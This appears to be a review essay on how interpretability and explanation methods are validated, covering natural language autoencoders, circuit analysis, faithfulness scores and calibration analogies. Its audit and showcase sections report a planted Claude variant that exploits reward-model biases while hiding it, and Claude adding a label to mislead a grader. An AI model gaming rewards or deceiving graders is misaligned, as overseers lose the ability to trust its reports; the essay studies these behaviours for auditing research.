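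The rule counts a transcript as aware if at least one of its 50 descriptions mentions an evaluation, which makes rare mentions look common. If each description had an independent 0.6% chance of mentioning an evaluation, about 26% of transcripts would count as aware. Neighbouring descriptions are not independent, so this is only a rough guide. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the rule arbitrary and recommend using the measure only for comparisons, since a rate of 20% does not mean that Claude believes it is in a test 20% of the time.

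In addition to the comparison with real use and the more realistic prompts, the researchers ran a third check, in which they pushed Claude's activations towards or away from a direction associated with being tested. The measure moved the same way, so chance is an unlikely explanation. This is weaker evidence about whether Claude believes it is being tested, because the direction came from prompts that announced a test and could represent the topic of testing instead.

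Two results support that concern. The measure flagged two of 50 transcripts from Anthropic's own use of Claude for coding, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. On SWE-bench, some descriptions named the benchmark, which may show only that Claude recognised the format.

The measure also missed awareness that Claude had expressed openly. In a test of whether Claude would blackmail an engineer, Claude stated its suspicion more often than the NLA detected it. This is partly because 50 random points can easily miss one sentence in a long response, but descriptions taken right next to the statement did not mention the suspicion either. Openly stated suspicion is the closest thing the experiment has to a known positive, so these misses suggest that a low reading is poor evidence that Claude suspects nothing.

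### The audit of a misaligned model

The planted target was the variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku that tries to please reward models. Researchers had trained it on invented documents about an Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, then trained it to act on 47 of those biases and hide that it was doing so. An auditing agent succeeded if it established that the model knew it was exploiting documented biases. Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, agents with an NLA succeeded 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for agents with other tools.

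The improvement is clear, but several choices may have helped the NLA:

- The researchers read activations from a layer where earlier work had already found a feature for reward-model bias. An NLA for a later layer mentioned individual biases but not the idea behind them. An auditor of an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose.
- They had extended the grading rules to give credit for evidence from a model's internals, because the older rules undervalued it. They tuned the grader on 22 reports that two of them had marked by hand.
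- The verbaliser started as a copy of the misaligned model, so it had learned about the invented study too. When it named the study, the information could have come from its own weights and not from the activation.

The last point hardly matters to an auditor who only wants to find the cause, but it matters a great deal for faithfulness, because the description may then reflect what the copy itself learned rather than what it read from the original. The NLA also didn't help agents find more of the individual biases. Agents did well without it when they could search the documents from the first stage of training.

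### The dispute over the showcase examples

Anthropic presented the method mainly through examples from its pre-release tests of Claude. None of these examples had a known correct explanation, but they differ in how much other evidence supports them.

| What Claude did | What the NLA's descriptions suggested | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Answered an English message in Russian | It took the user for a Russian speaker, even before the word "vodka" appeared | It still answered in Russian when "champagne" replaced "vodka", and researchers later found faulty training data |
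| Reported 491 although a rigged tool returned 492 | It had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that | A second method, attribution graphs, also found that the earlier answer had more influence |
| Gave an even number when asked for an odd one | It knew that its instructions rewarded even numbers | Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steering Claude accordingly produced more odd numbers |
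| Used a forbidden macro and added a label denying it | It wanted to mislead a grader | Only the related experiment with even numbers, on a different Claude model |

The first example is the best evidence for NLAs. The descriptions led the researchers to suspect that some training examples had questions translated into English but answers left in the original language, and they found such examples. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that nobody had asked the verbaliser about Russian. An activation oracle asked directly about the user's language can guess from the question, but the NLA had no such cue.

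The experiment with even numbers also improves on the rabbit rhyme, where replacing "rabbit" with "mouse" in a description might make the word "mouse" more likely whatever the model was planning. Replacing "reward" with "penalty" changed which numbers Claude chose, even though the edit added no mention of odd numbers. However, small changes to the prompt altered the behaviour, and the researchers could not reproduce it on the public version of the model.

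Šekrst and Geld argue that treating NLA descriptions as reports repeats a familiar mistake. A model's written reasoning is shaped to go with its answer and need not record how the model reached it. People also give sincere accounts of their choices that don't match the actual causes. Šekrst and Geld think NLAs bring back the problem they were supposed to solve, because someone now has to check the explanation of the explanation.

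Anthropic also warns that descriptions can be wrong about a model's reasoning and advises readers to confirm findings by other methods. But the subtitle of its announcement, "Turning Claude's thoughts into text", is a stronger claim than those caveats justify. The examples support a narrower claim, that NLAs can suggest hypotheses worth checking. In the Russian case, the faulty data confirm the hypothesis, and would do so even if half the sentences in the descriptions were false. In the macro case, the description of Claude's motive is most of the evidence, and readers have no comparable way to confirm it. Readers also can't tell from a handful of chosen successes how often a hypothesis from an NLA is wrong.

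### Later tests on natural behaviour

Testers can check some facts about an unmodified model by rerunning it. Bazzani and Mossing did this in November 2026 in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. They gave 31 multiple-choice questions to the model Qwen3-8B. A black square marked the correct option in the first 30 and a wrong option in the last. When Qwen got the last question wrong, they removed the square and asked again. If the answer changed, the square had influenced it. A language model then had to work out from the NLA's description which errors the square had caused.

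Scores on this task stopped improving after the first 100 training steps. A better NLA, which read several layers and earlier positions in the text, did not raise them meaningfully. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done under different conditions. They cite other work by Karvonen and colleagues, in which NLAs and several similar methods were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether a change to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. This is discouraging for audits, because asking why a model did something often means asking what it would have done if conditions had been different.

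NLAs did better at bringing out knowledge that a model has but can't readily report. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen to judge a writer's age group, native language or historical period. With almost all of their 32 phrasings of the question, Qwen was more accurate when it read descriptions of four to eight activations than when it read the text itself. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, was even more accurate from the text alone, so the same test would be uninformative about an NLA for Opus.

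In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) also used NLAs to find secret words planted in models. They applied the NLAs to the difference in activations between each altered model and its original, and recovered the word for most of the models.

Bazzani and Mossing found that performance on every task improved at first. Between steps 100 and 500, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became worse at indicating a text's historical period and at naming a plausible method for solving a maths problem. The verbaliser has limited space and may have replaced this information with details more useful for reconstruction. This is their most important result for the choice of score, because it means that someone who chose an NLA by its FVE would sometimes choose the less useful one.

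When a language model rewarded true claims and penalised false ones throughout training, the descriptions became vague, which is an easy way to avoid errors. Using the same reward only for a final 50 steps made the checkable claims considerably more accurate, with little loss on most other tests.

### Agreement with published explanations

When experts have already explained how a natural model works, testers can compare a new explanation with theirs. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) did this for six circuits from published studies. They gave an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 the components of each circuit and asked what each one did. Most were attention heads, the units within an attention layer that each move a particular kind of information. The agent designed its own experiments, making about 14 tool calls per component. It then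 grouped components with similar functions, and GPT-5 matched the agent's descriptions to those in the original study.

The agent came reasonably close to the experts, but so did a simpler system in which Claude read a fixed set of results once and ran no experiments of its own. The score therefore could not show whether a system had researched a circuit carefully. GPT-5 also had to choose among only two to seven expert descriptions per circuit, and with two, a random choice is right half the time.

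Claude may also have known some of the answers already. When the researchers asked it about the IOI circuit, it listed the individual heads and their functions without running any experiments. It had not mentioned this knowledge during the analysis. Its wording and score would not have revealed it either, because most of its explanations used different terms from the original paper and its results were imperfect. For a circuit it did not seem to remember, it could still guess an algorithm close to the published one from the task alone.

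To find out whether Claude was using the evidence at all, the researchers mixed its experimental results with shuffled ones:

(1 − α) × original result + α × shuffled result

Accuracy on the IOI circuit hardly changed as noise increased to α = 0.7, then dropped sharply. Noise would have made no difference if Claude had relied only on memory, so the drop shows that it used the results. The earlier stability is ambiguous, because Claude could have filled the gaps from memory or still recognised the pattern through the noise.

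The published explanations were not always reliable either. One study had labelled an attention head in Pythia-160M as attending to the previous word. On 150 ordinary texts, the head attended most to the previous word only 42% of the time. An agent that rejected the label would have lost marks, even though its description may have been better.

Haklay and colleagues propose a score that needs no experts. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output. They use the size of the change as a distance between heads and calculate a silhouette score for each grouping:

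(b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is a head's average distance to the others in its group, and b is its average distance to the nearest other group. If a = 0.2 and b = 0.3, the score is 0.33. A negative score means the head is closer to another group than to its own. On five circuits, the average score across heads was between 0.02 and 0.21 for the experts' groupings, between −0.13 and 0.07 for the agent's, and between −0.28 and −0.18 for random groupings.

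An advantage of this score is that remembering a grouping raises it only if that grouping fits the model. But the score depends only on which heads the agent groups together, so an agent could group them perfectly and describe every group wrongly without losing any points. Its rank correlation with the experts' judgement also varied, from 0.74 on the IOI circuit in GPT-2 to 0.03 on the one in Pythia.

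### When faithfulness criteria disagree

Feature attributions have general-purpose scores that need neither experts nor ground truth. In November 2026, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, proved that three common ones can rank the same explanations in opposite orders:

- **Comprehensiveness** is the drop in the model's score when testers remove the features that an explanation names. Higher is better.
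- **Sufficiency** is the drop when they keep only those features. Lower is better.
- **Infidelity** is the average squared difference between the change that the attributions predict and the change that occurs. Lower is better.

In an example from their paper, a bank's model refuses a loan, and the bank must name two main reasons. A short credit history and high use of existing credit raise the applicant's risk score by 4, but only when they occur together. A missed payment adds 3 and recent credit applications add 2.5, each independently. All four factors together add 9.5. Removing a factor means replacing its value with that of an approved applicant.

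| Reasons named | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payment, recent applications | 5.5 | 4 |
| Short history, missed payment | 7 | 6.5 |
| Short history, high credit use | 4 | 5.5 |

The second row does best on comprehensiveness, because removing the short history also removes the joint effect. The first row does best on sufficiency and the second row does worst, because a short history adds nothing without high credit use. Both calculations are correct and use the same model.

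Infidelity can disagree with both other criteria. Shapley values split the joint effect equally and give the four factors 2, 2, 3 and 2.5, so they select the first row. The effects of removing each factor alone are 4, 4, 3 and 2.5, which select the third. If testers remove one factor at a time, these individual effects predict every change exactly and have an infidelity of 0, while the Shapley values have an infidelity of (2² + 2²)/4 = 2. The individual effects therefore score better on infidelity, although their top two reasons do worse on both other criteria. If testers instead remove the short history and the high credit use together, the Shapley values score better, because they predict the actual drop of 4 while the individual effects predict a drop of 8.

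Shanklin and colleagues argue that the criteria test different claims, and are not better or worse measurements of one quantity. An explanation that names two factors could mean that the decision depends on them, or that they are enough to produce it. A tester therefore has to decide which claim the explanation makes before choosing a score.

Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo have proposed selecting reasons by Shapley values. In the loan example, this method would name the missed payment and the recent applications, but not the high credit use. If the record of high credit use is a mistake, the stated reasons won't prompt the applicant to check it, although correcting it would lower the risk score by 4, more than fixing either named factor. Individual effects would identify high credit use, but they fail when either of two problems is enough to trigger a penalty, as with the OR function.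 US rules require the stated reasons to be accurate, but they don't specify how a bank should treat joint effects.

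## Whether success on known targets supports trust on unknown ones

Every check on a natural task can pass a wrong explanation, so trust in a method usually rests partly on its record: it was right where researchers knew the answer. Extending that record to targets where nobody knows the answer takes four premises:

1. The ground truth at each known stage is right.
2. The stages cover the ways in which real targets could defeat the method.
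3. A ground-truth-free score that tracks correctness on known targets still tracks it on unknown ones.
4. Nobody tuned the method to the tests.

The premise about scores matters only when testers use a score to decide which explanations to believe. If any other premise is false, a method can explain every known target correctly and still be wrong about a natural one.

### Is there one right explanation?

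The ground truth seems reliable because testers built it in, and it is most reliable when they also build the network by hand. But Lee and colleagues accept that their hand-built networks do not replicate real-world conditions, so this reliability comes with narrower coverage.

The most serious objection to this premise is that one network can have many explanations that all meet the usual standards. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough to check candidate explanations one by one. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Simpler logic gates can be combined to produce XOR in several ways, such as "A or B, but not both" or "A without B, or B without A". These formulas give the same outputs through different intermediate steps. An explanation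 must state which steps the network takes and which neurons carry them out.

Méloux and colleagues searched in both directions common in circuit research. Starting from the network, they ran every possible subset of its neurons and connections on its own and kept the 85 that still computed XOR perfectly. They found an average of 536 consistent ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates, or more than 45,000 explanations in all. Starting from the algorithm, they took just two formulas for XOR and swapped the network's internal states between inputs to find neurons that behaved like the formulas' intermediate steps. This gave 159 perfect matches, with some for each formula.

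As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median count rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that starts from the network, and from 8 to 3,700 in the other search. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once lowered the counts, up to about four gates, so networks that perform more tasks may have fewer alternative interpretations. But in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

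Part of this result is less worrying because Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two different sets of neurons as two incompatible explanations. But the perfect matches for both formulas are a real conflict. A method could fail a staged test built on such a network by returning an explanation as good as the one designated as correct. On a natural network, the method would return one of many candidate explanations without indicating that the others exist.

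Something similar happens in natural language models. Goodfire, an interpretability company, showed that removing 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked how many neurons such a change requires. Yavuz tested three smaller models on two-step questions, such as one that goes from the Eiffel Tower to France and then from France to Paris. Copying the activity of 12 selected neurons from a question about the first step into the full question usually made the model prefer the intermediate answer (France).

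Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of the twelve neurons. On the *Lion King* question, 4, 8 or 7 neurons were enough, depending on the model. Across all questions, the full group changed the preferred answer in 28 cases. In 17 of these, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer alone. This was more common when the model's confidence in its original answer was low (13 of 15 cases) than when it was high (4 of 13), although Yavuz chose the cutoff between low and high confidence after seeing some of the results.

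However, different circuits can reflect the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to continue a repeated sequence, for example by producing D after seeing A B C D and later A B C. The circuits differed between common and rare words, and even between repeated runs on words of similar frequency. But connections that appeared only in the circuits for one frequency range also helped with the others. The connections shared by most ranges recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest.

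These tests might have been unable to detect a real difference. To check, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and confirmed in six of them that the rules relied on different components. In those six, the tests found that the circuits differed in function as well as structure. Still, the result for copying may not hold for other tasks. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that different defensible choices of analysis also led to different circuits, but that those circuits were not functionally interchangeable.

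*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that researchers report all the explanations that fit equally well instead of insisting on one. It gives two reasons why there may be several. The evidence may be too limited to choose between them, in which case restricting the permitted kinds of explanation helps. The network may also contain several mechanisms that would each be enough on its own, in which case researchers need interventions that better distinguish between them. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't always work, because two equally simple ones can be mirror images of each other.

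Méloux and colleagues also consider the pragmatic reply that an explanation only has to predict or control the model. That seems right for some purposes. Someone who wants to switch a behaviour off can use any of several sufficient groups of neurons, but finding out whether the behaviour will return by another route requires knowing about all of them. So the premise can hold, but only if testers first decide what the explanation is for and then accept every answer that serves that purpose.

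### Do the stages cover what can go wrong?

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, objects that real structures are certainly more complex than toy ones and may also be complex in a different way. If real structures were only more complex, a tester could make the known targets gradually harder and extrapolate from the decline in performance. But adding more single-direction features to a synthetic benchmark never produces a concept that spans several directions. Planted behaviours have the same problem, since two models that show a behaviour equally often can differ greatly in how readable it is.

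The value of several successes therefore depends on whether the stages can catch different faults. Suppose a method has an even chance of being reliable on natural targets. A reliable method passes each of three stages with probability 0.9, and an unreliable one with probability 0.5. If the results are independent, three passes give

P(reliable) = 0.5 × 0.9³ / (0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.5³) = 0.729 / 0.854 ≈ 0.85

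Now suppose that all three stages share a blind spot, so an unreliable method passes either all of them or none. It still has a 0.5 chance of passing, but that is now its chance of passing all three:

P(reliable) = 0.729 / (0.729 + 0.5) ≈ 0.59

| Unreliable method's results | After one pass | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| All or none | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.59 |

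In the bottom row, further passes slightly lower the probability, because an unreliable method that has passed one stage is certain to pass the rest, while a reliable one can still fail by chance. Real sequences presumably fall between the two rows, but nobody has measured where. A tester who counts stages without asking what they have in common is implicitly using the top row.

A defender of staged validation can reply that known targets don't have to resemble real ones in every respect. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) argues this for synthetic tests of concept bottleneck models, which predict human-named concepts and then derive a decision from them. Its findings on automation depend on many conditions having to hold at once. According to the paper, these findings should transfer to tasks with the same structure, such as checking whether a document is valid. The paper doesn't claim that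 the exact figures will transfer, and it says accuracies and savings may be lower on real data.

Whether the known and unknown targets share the structure that made the method succeed or fail is a better question than whether the known target looks realistic. People can see that the structure is shared in document checking, but in a language model the structure is often what the explanation is supposed to reveal, so assuming it is shared makes the argument circular.

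Testing the individual explanation again can make the argument less circular. *Position* (2026) proposes changing the inputs so that the supposed mechanism still works but competing shortcuts do not, then checking whether the explanation still predicts the model's behaviour. For the horse classifier, the changed inputs would be photographs without source tags, but only a tester who already suspected the tags would think to use them.

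### Does the score keep its meaning?

On modules with known answers, SASC's accuracy rose with its explanation score. Evidence like this leads researchers to use a score on natural targets. But even a score that works equally well on both kinds of target can mislead them if correct explanations are rarer for natural targets.

Suppose a score accepts 90% of correct explanations and 20% of wrong ones. On known targets, half of the method's explanations are correct. Of 1,000 explanations, the score accepts 450 correct and 100 wrong ones, so an accepted explanation is right 82% of the time. On natural targets, the score has the same acceptance rates, but only a tenth of the explanations are correct. Of 1,000 explanations, it accepts 90 correct and 180 wrong ones, so an accepted explanation is right 33% of the time.

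Testers can notice this particular shift without ground truth, because the share of accepted explanations falls from 55% to 27%. If the two acceptance rates hold, they can even work out the share of correct explanations:

share correct = (share accepted − 0.2) / 0.7

A stricter cut-off also helps. If it accepts 60% of correct explanations and 2% of wrong ones, an accepted explanation is right 77% of the time, even when only a tenth of all explanations tested are correct. However, this cut-off also rejects 40% of correct explanations.

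The acceptance rates themselves can change, and then neither remedy works. In the brain study by Antonello and colleagues, a score much like SASC's only weakly predicted success in the scanner, while the stability score predicted it strongly. So the premise can hold for one score and fail for another on the same targets, and researchers need at least some outcomes from the natural stage to tell which scores it holds for.

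Another experiment by Yavuz shows that a wrong explanation of a natural model can pass the usual checks, in this case the explanation that 12 neurons in the small model Qwen3-0.6B hold its knowledge of capitals. The model chose between two options for a country's capital, such as Paris and Stockholm. Setting the 12 selected neurons to zero reduced its preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons made almost no difference. The neurons' individual effects added up almost exactly to their combined effect, and zeroing the same group had a similar effect on new questions.

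But when Yavuz replaced the neurons' values with their values from other capital questions, the model's preference hardly changed. The values were nearly the same for every question and showed no sign of carrying information about Paris, so zeroing them had removed a constant the model relies on. A score based on the first set of checks would accept the wrong explanation. If such constants are common in natural models and rare in a tester's known targets, the false acceptance rate measured on the known targets will underestimate the rate on natural models.

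### Did anyone fit the method to the tests?

Developers rarely submit the first version of a method. Suppose they try ten variants and report the one that passes all three stages. With the probabilities above, an unreliable variant passes all three with probability 0.125. If all ten are unreliable and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.875¹⁰, or about 74%. If all ten are reliable, it is almost 100%. If these two cases were equally likely at the start, the reported variant has only a 58% chance of being reliable, compared with 85% for the earlier method that passed the same three stages.

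Researchers can also design the tests around a method. Sanchez and Yu (2026), in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, grade methods in five tiers. The fourth covers tests with known ground truth in realistic settings, and the fifth requires that an explanation lead to a new experiment or intervention whose outcome confirms it. The fifth is attractive because it tests the explanation on the real target, whether or not that target resembles the synthetic ones. Their main example, a method for finding interacting genes called the iterative random forest, does well throughout. However, they also report that developing this method inspired the framework's principles, so its good marks are weaker evidence than the same marks would be for an unrelated method.

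The usual defence is to fix the tests beforehand and hide the answers. Nowak (2026), in *AllotNet*, did this for a model that describes how people would distribute scarce humanitarian aid. The preferences behind real judgements are unknown, so Nowak first created a synthetic population with known preferences and simulated 5.6 million sessions. Training never had access to those preferences. The model passed all sixteen prespecified checks, but two were weaker than their titles suggest, and Nowak relaxed a separate threshold for the compressed version afterwards.

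Nowak has not yet trained the model on real data. The real study will yield several orders of magnitude fewer judgements than the synthetic one. By a common rule of thumb, that is too few for the model, and Nowak has registered an older statistical method for comparison at that scale. Careful handling of the answer key therefore protects against tuning but does not solve the problem of coverage.

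### Calibrating instruments

Physicists face the same problem when they build an instrument to measure something new, so they first calibrate it by checking it on something known. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998) gives the example of a new spectrometer, which separates light into its component wavelengths. If it reproduces the Balmer series, a familiar set of lines in the light from hydrogen, physicists have more reason to believe its other readings.

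The sociologist Harry Collins argued that success on known targets can't always justify trust on unknown ones. Scientists judge whether a result is correct by whether it came from a good instrument, but they judge the instrument by whether it gives correct results. When nobody knows the correct result, this reasoning is circular, a problem he called the *experimenters' regress*. In his view, scientists resolve it by negotiation, which depends partly on their careers and interests.

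Collins's main example was the early search for gravitational waves. The physicist Joseph Weber claimed to have detected them, but six other experiments found nothing. Weber's critics inserted pulses of known energy into their own detectors and detected them, whereas Weber's method of analysis missed such pulses. Collins replied that the pulses need not have settled the dispute, because one could question whether they resembled gravitational waves. Weber could have defended his claim for longer by rejecting the test. Collins's argument is close to Wentworth's objection, with the pulse in the role of the synthetic target.

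Allan Franklin, a physicist and philosopher who co-wrote the encyclopedia entry, thinks the physicists had good reasons for their verdict. The critics had exchanged data and programs, and had applied Weber's preferred analysis to their own data without finding a signal. Weber had made a programming error that produced false coincidences between his two detectors, and had reported coincidences in data recorded four hours apart. Franklin adds in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics* that the case is unusual, because in most experiments the calibration signal is clearly adequate. Collins denies having called the critics irrational. He and Franklin seem fairly close on the role of the calibration pulses, since Franklin's case also rests on much more than the pulses.

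Most tests of explanation methods are probably like the gravitational-wave case. Researchers have no agreed argument that a planted goal resembles a natural one in the way that hydrogen light in the laboratory resembles other light. Weber's critics also had the advantage of putting their pulses into the same detectors they used for the search, whereas researchers usually test an explanation method on one network and apply it to another. The pulses made the critics' failure to find waves believable. An auditor who reports that a model has no hidden goal needs similar evidence that the method would have found one in that model.

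Collins accepts that the circle is easy to break when everyone agrees on what counts as success. He followed a scientist who struggled to build copies of a type of laser, but everyone could tell whether a copy worked, because a working laser could vaporise concrete. Some explanations can be tested in a similar way. When Claude answered an English message in Russian, researchers used the explanation to find faulty training data that anyone could inspect.

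Physics also has examples of poor coverage and tuning. The original design of one particle experiment recorded an event only if it produced a muon, a heavier relative of the electron. It could measure charged currents, the interactions it was built for, but would have missed neutral currents, which produce no such muon. Morpurgo searched for particles with a fraction of the electron's charge. His apparatus at first gave a continuous range of charges. After he moved its plates further apart, it gave only whole multiples of the electron's charge, and he reported finding no fractional charges.

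The sociologist Andrew Pickering stressed that Morpurgo had adjusted the apparatus until the results fitted a theory he was willing to accept. Franklin replied that many earlier experiments had established whole charges, so the continuous range of measured charges showed that something was wrong. Both points apply to explanation methods. Repairing a method that fails on a known target is reasonable, but the repair may also leave it unable to detect anything unlike that target.

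### Recovering planted values in statistics

Statisticians have a more formal version of staged validation called *parameter recovery*, in which they check whether a fitting procedure can find the values they used to simulate data. *Estimating the Reliability and Stability of Cognitive Processes Contributing to Responses* describes the steps for a psychological model. Researchers fit the model to real participants' answers, simulate new answers from the fitted values, fit the model again to the simulated answers, and compare the two sets of values.

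Refitting a model to data simulated from its own fitted values can expose an explanation that is not unique. Suppose a model predicts a response as a × b × stimulus. Data simulated with a = 2 and b = 3 fit equally well with a = 1 and b = 6, so the second fit may return different values even though it predicts every response perfectly. The known targets also stay close to the real ones, because the simulation starts from values fitted to real people. But recovering those values doesn't show that people work as the model assumes.

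*Simulation-based calibration* does something similar for Bayesian inference, which starts with a *prior* (a distribution of plausible values) and updates it with data to get a *posterior*. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues introduced the procedure in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (2018). A tester draws a value from the prior, simulates data from it, runs the algorithm on the data, draws, say, nine values from the resulting posterior, and counts how many are smaller than the true value. Over many repetitions, each count from 0 to 9 should occur equally often. If 0 and 9 are too common, the algorithm's posteriors are too narrow, because the true value falls outside the range of the nine draws too often.

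*Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (Modrák, 2022) points out that earlier versions of the test could never detect an algorithm that ignores the data and returns the prior. The true value and the nine draws then all come from the same distribution, so every count is equally likely and the algorithm passes. Comparing quantities that also depend on the data, such as the probability of the data given each value, fixes this. Heat maps that stay much the same after a network's weights are scrambled are a similar case.

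Talts and colleagues limit their claim to the assumed model and prior. Even within those limits, an algorithm might work for most datasets and fail on the one that matters, so Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues (2025) test it near the observed data in *Posterior SBC*. *Simulations in Statistical Workflows* (2025) describes the procedure. They draw parameter values from the posterior for the real data, simulate a new dataset from each, run the algorithm on the real and simulated data together, and check whether it is well calibrated for the values they drew.

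The equivalent for an explanation method would be to build known targets around the model under study, which researchers can do only roughly. A statistician can simulate data at will from a process they have written down, but nobody has a comparable description of the mechanisms that ordinary training produces in a language model.

### Does failing count for more than passing?

With the probabilities used earlier, success on known targets does support trust on unknown ones, but by less than failure reduces it. A pass multiplies the odds that a method is reliable by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, while a failure divides them by 0.5/0.1 = 5. Starting from an even chance, one pass raises the probability to 0.64 and one failure lowers it to 0.17. Offsetting a single failure takes about three independent passes.

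In *Pando*, Zhong and colleagues gave up some realism so that they would know the planted rules exactly. They argue that methods which struggle in such a favourable setting are unlikely to solve real audits. They also ran an automated search of 78 experiments, which found little improvement over the gradient-based methods. This makes it less likely that the poor results were due only to the choice of settings.

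A known target can be harder than a natural one in a way that matters to a method, though, as the small gradients in InterpBench's models suggest. *Pando* used existing sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2, and these may have no feature for a rule that someone planted in the model later. An auditor who examines the original model would not have this problem. If a flaw in the test makes reliable methods fail 40% of the time instead of 10%, a failure lowers the probability that a method is reliable only from 0.5 to 0.44.

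A pass can also be stronger evidence than a failure if the test is hard enough. Suppose a reliable method passes 60% of the time and an unreliable one 5%. A pass then multiplies the odds that a method is reliable by 12, while a failure divides them by only about 2.4. In general, a pass is strong evidence when unreliable methods almost never pass, and a failure is strong evidence when reliable methods rarely fail but unreliable ones often do. Early stages tend to be easy, so they are better at ruling methods out. An unreliable method would seldom lead researchers to a batch of faulty training data by luck, so one such discovery could outweigh several passes on toy networks, provided that the researchers also report the leads that proved false.

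## How to design the sequence of tests

The value of a passed test depends mostly on choices testers make before they run the method. The steps below cover those choices in the order testers need to make them.

### State the claim and list the differences

The claim "this neuron detects pets" could mean that pets activate the neuron, that nothing else does, or that the network uses the neuron to recognise pets. Testers can check the first two by showing the network new pictures, but they have to change the neuron's activity to check the third. Barez and colleagues treat faithfulness, completeness, stability and causal validity as separate dimensions, each with its own measures, so the choice of measure depends on the claim.

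*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that claims should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and that none of four common families of methods yet meets all three standards. Other kinds of AI testing often have similar problems. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review of 445 language model benchmarks, more than half of which either didn't define what they measured or used a contested definition.

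Testers then list how the real targets differ from the ones they can build. Natural neurons may activate rarely, respond to several unrelated things, or respond to something that has no name. Testers can build some of these differences into a stage, and they should report the rest as limits on the claim.

### Change one difference at a time

If two stages differ in several ways, nobody can tell which difference caused a drop in performance. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, met this problem with descriptions of sparse autoencoder features. One automated scorer had an average correlation of 0.478 on short snippets centred on the feature's strongest response, but 0.331 on longer passages cut at random points. When Chen varied length and centring separately, the shorter length raised the score by 0.084, while centring made almost no difference (−0.006), even though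 it reveals where the response is.

Schwettmann and colleagues added noise to 15% of the numeric functions in the FIND benchmark, replaced part of the output with random values in 15%, and replaced the formula with a small trained network in 15%. A tester can compare a method's success rate on each of these groups with its rate on clean functions.

A method may cope with two complications separately but not together, so the last known stage should combine them.

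### Use one score throughout, and test the score too

At least one score has to work at every stage, including the natural one. Otherwise the stages with known answers provide no evidence about what a high score means when the answer is unknown. For descriptions of neurons, this score should use ordinary text or pictures that the method did not see when it wrote the description. Oikarinen and colleagues warn against relying only on inputs generated from the description. Such inputs never cover everything that fits the neuron's true concept, so the score favours descriptions that are too narrow.

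A second score should have a different format from the first. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found that some correlated more strongly with benchmarks of similar design than with benchmarks meant to measure the same concept. Agreement between two stages could likewise come from a shared question format.

Every stage also needs negative controls, because a method that correctly finds nothing in a simple program may still invent themes in a large network. The score needs controls of its own:

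- The known correct explanation should score at or near the top. The perfect dictionary that scored below 11 trained ones failed this check.
- An explanation taken from a different target should score close to zero.
- A rule that never reads the explanation should score lower than one that does.

Chen shows why the last control matters. In a common test, a language model reads a description of a feature and a passage with some words marked, then decides whether the marked words fit the description. The software that built the test marked an average of 3.6 tokens (words or parts of words) in passages that did not activate the feature, but 1.9 in those that did. A rule that only counted marks reached an accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models. That rule relied on information about how many marks the non-activating passages carried, but a version without this information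 still reached 0.902 on 500 new features, compared with 0.844 for the language models.

The language models may not have used this shortcut. When Chen removed it, the accuracy of the one original scorer that could be rerun hardly changed, and Chen does not claim that published rankings are wrong. But a score of 0.838 is weak evidence for a description if a rule that ignores the description can score higher. The automated scorer clearly passed the shuffling control on the passages cut at random points, with a correlation of 0.331 for real descriptions and 0.013 for shuffled ones.

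Testers should also plant the fault they are looking for and check that their test detects it. Chen's preregistered test found no evidence that centring had distorted the ranking of features. But when Chen planted a centring cue in real data, the same test missed it in all 200 attempts.

### Fix the pass marks and hide some targets

Testers who choose a pass mark after seeing the results can usually find one that their method meets. *Located but Not Releasable* (2026) archived its thresholds, test sets, random seeds and the exact wording of each possible conclusion before collecting data. All three tests in the first stage missed their thresholds, so the next stage followed the plans written for that case.

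The rule should also allow for measurement error. *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026), a study of the geometry of autoencoder features, judged each prediction by where the confidence interval fell relative to the smallest difference that would matter. The main result was the opposite of the prediction, and the fixed rule kept the researchers from explaining it away. Software can enforce such rules. In *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026), the experiment would not start unless the protocol file matched the registered version exactly.

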